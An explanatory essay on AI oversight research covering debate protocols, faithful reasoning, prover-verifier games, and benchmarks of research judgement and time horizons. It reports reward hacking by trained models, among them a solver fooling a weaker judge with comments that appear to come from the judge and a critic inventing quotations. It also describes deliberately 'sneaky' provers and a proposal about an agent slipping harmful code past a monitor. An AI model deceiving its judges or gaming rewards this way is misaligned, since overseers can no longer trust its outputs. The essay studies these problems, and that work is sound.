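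An honest prover with a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of rounds. The guaranteed reward shrinks quickly for delicate arguments. A chain of 1,000 steps, split in half ten times, has *ρ* = 2 at each split, so the guaranteed reward is about 1/2,000. Training on such arguments would need roughly a thousand debates for one useful signal, which is hardly better than checking steps at random. The method therefore helps most with conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest formal proofs instead.

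If the prover has only a delicate argument for a true answer, the method rejects the answer. This is safer than accepting a false one, but the problem of obfuscated arguments remains for those questions. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The method doesn't correct systematic mistakes in human judgement either.

The bound on the estimator's computation also grows eightfold with every extra subclaim in a split, so ten subclaims would multiply it by about a billion. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it builds that estimator using the true answers, which nobody would have during training, so training might never find it. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the theorem's definition of stability, after three of its authors found an error in an earlier version.

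Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text. The models learned to exploit each other's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute this failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. But their models had only a billion parameters, and models that small struggle even to read passages of several thousand words. The estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. The same experiment with a strong model would be much more informative.

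### Reasoning that is easier to check

Even without a debate, a judge can read a model's written reasoning, but this helps only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the model's answer depends on it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question makes the reasoning more faithful. They gave an early Claude model 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model answered some sets of subquestions in one context and others in separate contexts, as in factored cognition.

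To measure faithfulness, they inserted mistakes into the reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. They also added something misleading to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and measured how much accuracy changed.

| Method | Correct answers | Answer changed after inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with a misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 79.7% | not applicable | −10.5 points |
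| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Answering each subquestion in a separate context lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary reasoning, but made the model much harder to mislead. The model answering a subquestion never saw the suggested answer. When the model wrote out subquestions but answered them all in one context, it became easier to mislead.

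A model that changes its answer when a mistake is inserted into its steps depends on those steps, so an undetected error is also more likely to make its answer wrong. This dependence is an advantage only if someone checks the steps.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions more clearly while leaving each solution whole. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. They then trained a smaller model to recognise correct solutions, and rewarded the larger model for convincing it, with correct solutions when playing a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when playing a "sneaky" role.

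Over several rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only a model as the checker. But they became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, which contained subtler mistakes. The helpful solver also got fewer problems right than the model trained only for correctness, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The method needs problems with known answers, so it is unclear how it would work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

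### Debates between current models

Early experiments on debate often hid the evidence from the judge. As *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could quote from it, while the judge had only their arguments. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. With the story hidden from the judge, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training models to debate made the judge more accurate, which earlier attempts had failed to achieve. But a judge who can't read the story benefits from any good quotation, so this is weak evidence that debate helps people follow difficult reasoning.

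Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see the whole task and the proposed answer. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The last column gives the judge's gain over consultancy, in points of F1 averaged over right and wrong solutions:

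| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks the judge can solve alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |

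A simpler prompt halved the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In June 2026, they revised their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* to add mathematics problems, and instead described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Five pairs of models are too few to decide between these explanations.

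Training puts more pressure on the judge, because the models can learn its weaknesses. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that appeared to come from the judge itself. The judge's rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak:

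| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. That is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without an answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

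The critic also learned to fool the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues capped its critiques at 50 to 150 words. It still quibbled over wording, and it invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. In a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a motivated defence attorney, who may argue a bad case as long as the process gives the right result. They admit that their critic, which used capital letters and demanded a verdict, fell short of this ideal, and that a word limit may also cut out good objections.

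A round of rebuttal helped the weakened judge but not the normal one. This partly agrees with Elasky and colleagues, who found no benefit from rebuttals but didn't train their models. Kenton and colleagues also asked the solver for numbered steps of limited length, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, so dividing an argument into visible steps doesn't by itself protect a judge.

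These newer experiments are good evidence that an opponent's objections can help a weaker judge. But the judge could read the whole solution and debate, so the experiments don't test whether a judge can rely on one small piece of an argument too long to read, which is where obfuscated arguments cause trouble.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Kirchner, Jan Leike and colleagues describe "discrimination is easier than generation" as a central hypothesis of many such methods, including the debate proposal that Christiano co-wrote. The alignment researcher John Wentworth denies that checking is easier in general, and also doubts that hard problems can be split into parts. Pace's Alignment Forum page about the lab Ought lists both Christiano's post supporting the lab and Wentworth's *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*.

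Some solutions, such as a completed sudoku, are much easier to check than to find. Computer scientists often illustrate this with NP problems, but they define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so these examples can't show how common such problems are. In other cases, checking is clearly harder. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no method can tell for every program whether it stops. Obfuscated arguments are another example, since a debater can produce 1,024 claims far more easily than a judge can find the false one. Wentworth is therefore right that checking a solution is not in general easier than producing one.

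Christiano and Leike could reply that developers can choose what the judge checks. A model can learn to write solutions that are easy to follow, and a critic can supply the evidence against a bad one. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a good objection to a program was an input that made it fail, which takes seconds to test. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one logic puzzle in eight, but it judged solutions much better with a critic's help. This is good evidence that a judge can use help on problems it mostly can't solve.

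However, it is much easier to show that a solution has a flaw than that it has none. A program that passes a thousand tests is still wrong if it fails on one other input. If the critic raises only weak objections or none, the judge has to infer from this that the solution has no serious flaw. This works if the critic would probably have found one, but with an obfuscated argument it can't be expected to. Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant defending a right solution or attacking a wrong one. The critic learned only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify the solutions accurately by itself.

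What the judge has to decide also affects how much easier checking becomes. Kenton and colleagues' judge ruled on the final answer, and a solution with a mistake can still end in the right number. A judge that noticed a mistake might therefore have had to solve the problem itself. If it had instead been deciding whether every step was valid, finding one mistake would have been enough to reject the solution.

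Wentworth's doubt about splitting problems would remain even if checking were always easier. A judge who can quickly evaluate a whole film review may still fail when the evidence arrives in pieces, as Ought's judges did when no single piece showed what was missing. Barnes and Christiano themselves think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to check. For those decisions, they suggest studying when people can trust what a model has learned from data, such as an intuition that has proved right on many earlier problems.

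## Research judgement, where there is no answer key

Researchers often decide what to study next using the kind of learned intuition that Barnes and Christiano had in mind. No test can grade the decision when they make it, and the results may take months to arrive. But an evaluator can ask several experienced people to judge the same proposals separately. How often they reach the same verdict, called rater agreement, gives a first idea of whether anyone can check such judgements.

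### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used this approach to test how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal is to test whether an AI agent trying to get harmful code past a monitor gains anything from noticing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience graded the proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher), and rated their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

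To estimate agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. The two pairs hadn't discussed the proposals with each other, so a persuasive researcher couldn't raise agreement by winning over a partner. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for proposals that answered the same question:

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
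|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. With discussion alone, overall agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Agreement among strong-confidence preferences rose by nine points after discussion, but each figure is based on only 65 to 76 comparisons, so the rise could be luck. Fewer than one in five comparisons passed the filter, and on the rest, experienced researchers agreed no more often than chance.

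Even 68% is modest. Corrected for chance, it comes to about 0.36, almost the same as the doctors' agreement on single HealthBench items.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
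| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

These causes of disagreement need different remedies. Rereading the proposal can clear up a misreading, and a literature search can turn up the earlier work. A dispute over whether a technique will work has a right answer, but somebody has to run the experiment to find it. If two researchers agree on all the facts but one cares more about novelty, no experiment can settle their disagreement.

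Disagreement between competent people therefore doesn't always mean that a task has no right answer. In about a quarter of these cases, the answer probably exists but nobody knows it yet.

### Two estimates for the final benchmark

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. They included pairs whose proposals answered different questions, because all the scores use the same scale. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

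In 74 of these pairs the proposals answer different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal at random from the two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who set the label. The preferred proposal got the higher score in 77% of cases, excluding seven ties.

This method probably underestimates agreement because some people grade more strictly than others. Suppose a strict researcher would give proposal A 3 points and proposal B 2, while a generous one would give them 5 and 4. Both prefer A. But if the strict researcher's score is drawn for A and the generous one's for B, B wins by 4 to 3.

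Using only researchers who scored both proposals avoids this. Agreement then rises to 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs have such researchers. The 83% is closer to the usual meaning of agreement, while the 77% covers nearly the whole benchmark. With samples this small, the two figures are compatible. The limit of ten pairs per proposal adds further uncertainty, because removing a different selection of pairs would have given anywhere from 70% to 82%.

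### What the filters remove

Almost three quarters of the researchers' scores were 2 or 3, so most proposals were close in quality. Baig and colleagues required a gap of two points, which excluded the close decisions that a research group probably faces most often. The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a difference that one expert found obvious.

Other choices narrow the benchmark further. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. When choosing proposals, Baig and colleagues favoured those that resembled existing human-written ones. They thought this raised quality but reduced novelty, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether a model can spot an unusual good idea.

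The filters are still reasonable. If experts agree no more often than chance on the unfiltered comparisons, a model's score on them would mean very little. A model that scores poorly on the clear cases is unlikely to manage the close ones. A high score would be harder to interpret, because a model could do well on clear cases and still be useless for close decisions.

### Does agreement show that the judges are right?

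Suppose each pair has one truly better proposal, and two judges each pick it with probability *q*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

With 77% agreement, *q* is about 87%. But 13% also solves the equation, because two judges who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right, so agreement alone can't rule out the lower value.

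The judges' errors may also be correlated. Baig and colleagues recruited all ten researchers from two AI safety organisations, where the researchers may have read the same papers and formed the same opinions. If everyone there overrates a fashionable technique, the judges will agree more but be less accurate.

The rate at which two judges agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, but not a lower one. When they disagree about which proposal is better, one of them must be wrong. Judges who agree 53% of the time disagree 47% of the time, so they must be wrong at least 23.5% of the time on average, even if their errors are related. Their average accuracy therefore can't be above 76.5%. At 77% agreement, the limit is 88.5%.

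To find out whether the judges are right, someone would have to carry out both proposals in a sample of pairs and compare the results. Even then, people would have to decide which result mattered more.

### How the models did

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. The lowest score was 41%. If all 19 had guessed independently, the expected top score would have been about 60%.

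Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions. That would mean it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is far worse than guessing.

The models seem to have done badly on those 18 pairs because they favoured the proposal that answered the question better, although they, like the researchers, had been told to judge the quality of the idea. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, scores on these pairs rose by 17 points. A manager who asks a question usually wants the proposal that answers it, so this tendency may do little harm elsewhere. But it means that part of the gap between models and people comes from failing to keep to the task's scope, and not necessarily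 from poor research judgement.

Giving the models examples of researchers' preferences raised some scores and not others. The gains may not be trustworthy, because the models' written explanations often relied on which techniques a particular researcher liked. One person provided 41% of the labels, so a model could raise its score considerably by learning that person's taste.

### Judging whether a plan is sound

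It may be easier to judge whether one research plan is sound, meaning that its experiments can properly test its hypothesis. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They kept papers whose reviewers broadly agreed on soundness and gave it a clearly high or low average score. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. After further checks, 1,099 proposals remained.

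Twelve models judged these proposals with a standard prompt and with a strict one, which told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong:

| Model | Sound plans accepted (standard) | Unsound plans accepted (standard) | Sound plans accepted (strict) | Unsound plans accepted (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 66.4% | 27.8% |
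| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% | 80.3% | 60.4% | 23.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 91.8% | 74.0% | 36.2% | 19.9% |

On average, the strict prompt made the models accept fewer plans but didn't make them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. They accepted sound plans 18 percentage points more often than unsound ones with the standard prompt, and 16 points more often with the strict prompt. But the effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 became better at telling the two apart, while GPT-5.4 rejected every plan.

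If half of all plans are sound, about 55% of the plans an average model accepts with the standard prompt will be sound, and about 65% with the strict one. But with the strict prompt, the model would also reject almost two thirds of the sound plans.

The labels may be unfair to the models because the reviewers had read the complete papers, and a plan that looks sound can still produce unconvincing results. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Models accepted 64.8% of the plans that these researchers considered unsound, so most of the problem remains. But only one researcher judged each plan, so we don't know how often two would have agreed.

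### A research problem with a score

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing problems where a program can measure progress. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents then saw its score on three to five benchmarks and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

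For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a model from 60% to 80% gives a share of one half. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method with shares of 90% and 10% on two benchmarks has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

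Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and improve it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so its score is partly luck.

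When agents are judged by a single number, they may find ways to raise it without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues took several precautions against this. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program did the scoring. Another model read the agents' code and blocked any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. A method that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

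Each behaviour also had a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Using several benchmarks and a hidden test seems to have kept the score close to what people cared about.

Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents may not need guidance from experienced people. That may be true for problems like these, where a bad idea wastes half an hour and the score reveals the mistake. Good judgement about where to start matters much more when each attempt takes months. People had also already made the important judgement when they decided that these benchmarks were a fair measure of deception and the other behaviours.

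### METR's checkable and uncheckable tasks

METR tested both kinds of work in its November 2026 report. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. (Naam's comparison gives a similar figure, 26.7 hours, but that was an estimate for an 80% success rate.) The 50% time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

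The 27-hour horizon is imprecise because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

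Longer time horizons don't translate evenly into greater ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

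To test models on work without checkable answers, METR had them design new AI evaluations, which its staff then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the same and adds that METR graded Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

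These accounts are compatible if an evaluation can pass METR's bar and still not be good enough for METR to use. The grades are more informative than the count of useful evaluations, which was presumably also zero a year ago and so wouldn't show any improvement.

Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) had used a similar task based on LMCA, a dataset of arguments that experts have rated. As with TASTE, success on LMCA means agreeing with the experts.

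METR had seen the same contrast in earlier tests. Its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) found that the model solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had managed, but chose poorly which measures of success and information to focus on in an open-ended research task. By September, Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

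### A growing gap or a constant lag

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). This could be because, as Jason Wei points out, AI is easiest to train on tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

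Benjamin Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that harder-to-verify tasks won’t hold AI back for long. Todd says people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly, and puts AI only a couple of years behind on these tasks. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match experts on LMCA in the first half of 2028. Todd accepts that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average.

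The two positions can both be right about the same data. In this invented example, the time horizon for checkable tasks doubles every four months, and the horizon for judgement tasks starts two years behind:

| Time | Checkable tasks | Judgement tasks, same doubling time | Judgement tasks, doubling every eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 32 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| In one year | 256 hours | 4 hours | 1.4 hours |
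| In two years | 2,048 hours | 32 hours | 4 hours |

If judgement tasks have the same doubling time, the gap in hours becomes enormous, but they stay two years behind. With the slower doubling time, the lag grows from two years to three. A "growing chasm" could describe either case, but only the slower doubling time is a problem for Todd's argument.

The evidence can't yet separate these cases. METR has few judgement tasks, and nearly all the models on TASTE are too close to chance to show a trend. Todd also cites sales of AI-written books, but people buying them is weak evidence of good judgement. Todd's better example is a benchmark in which models design experiments to improve another model, and score higher if they reach the same result with less computing power. Scores on it began rising faster around the start of 2026. But this benchmark tests research taste with an answer key, so it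 covers only experiments that are quick enough to run and easy to score.

The researchers spent about 90 hours in all rating and discussing the proposals in TASTE, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs that survived. Baig and colleagues would need about four times as many pairs, and some 360 hours of experts' time, to halve the margin of error to five points.
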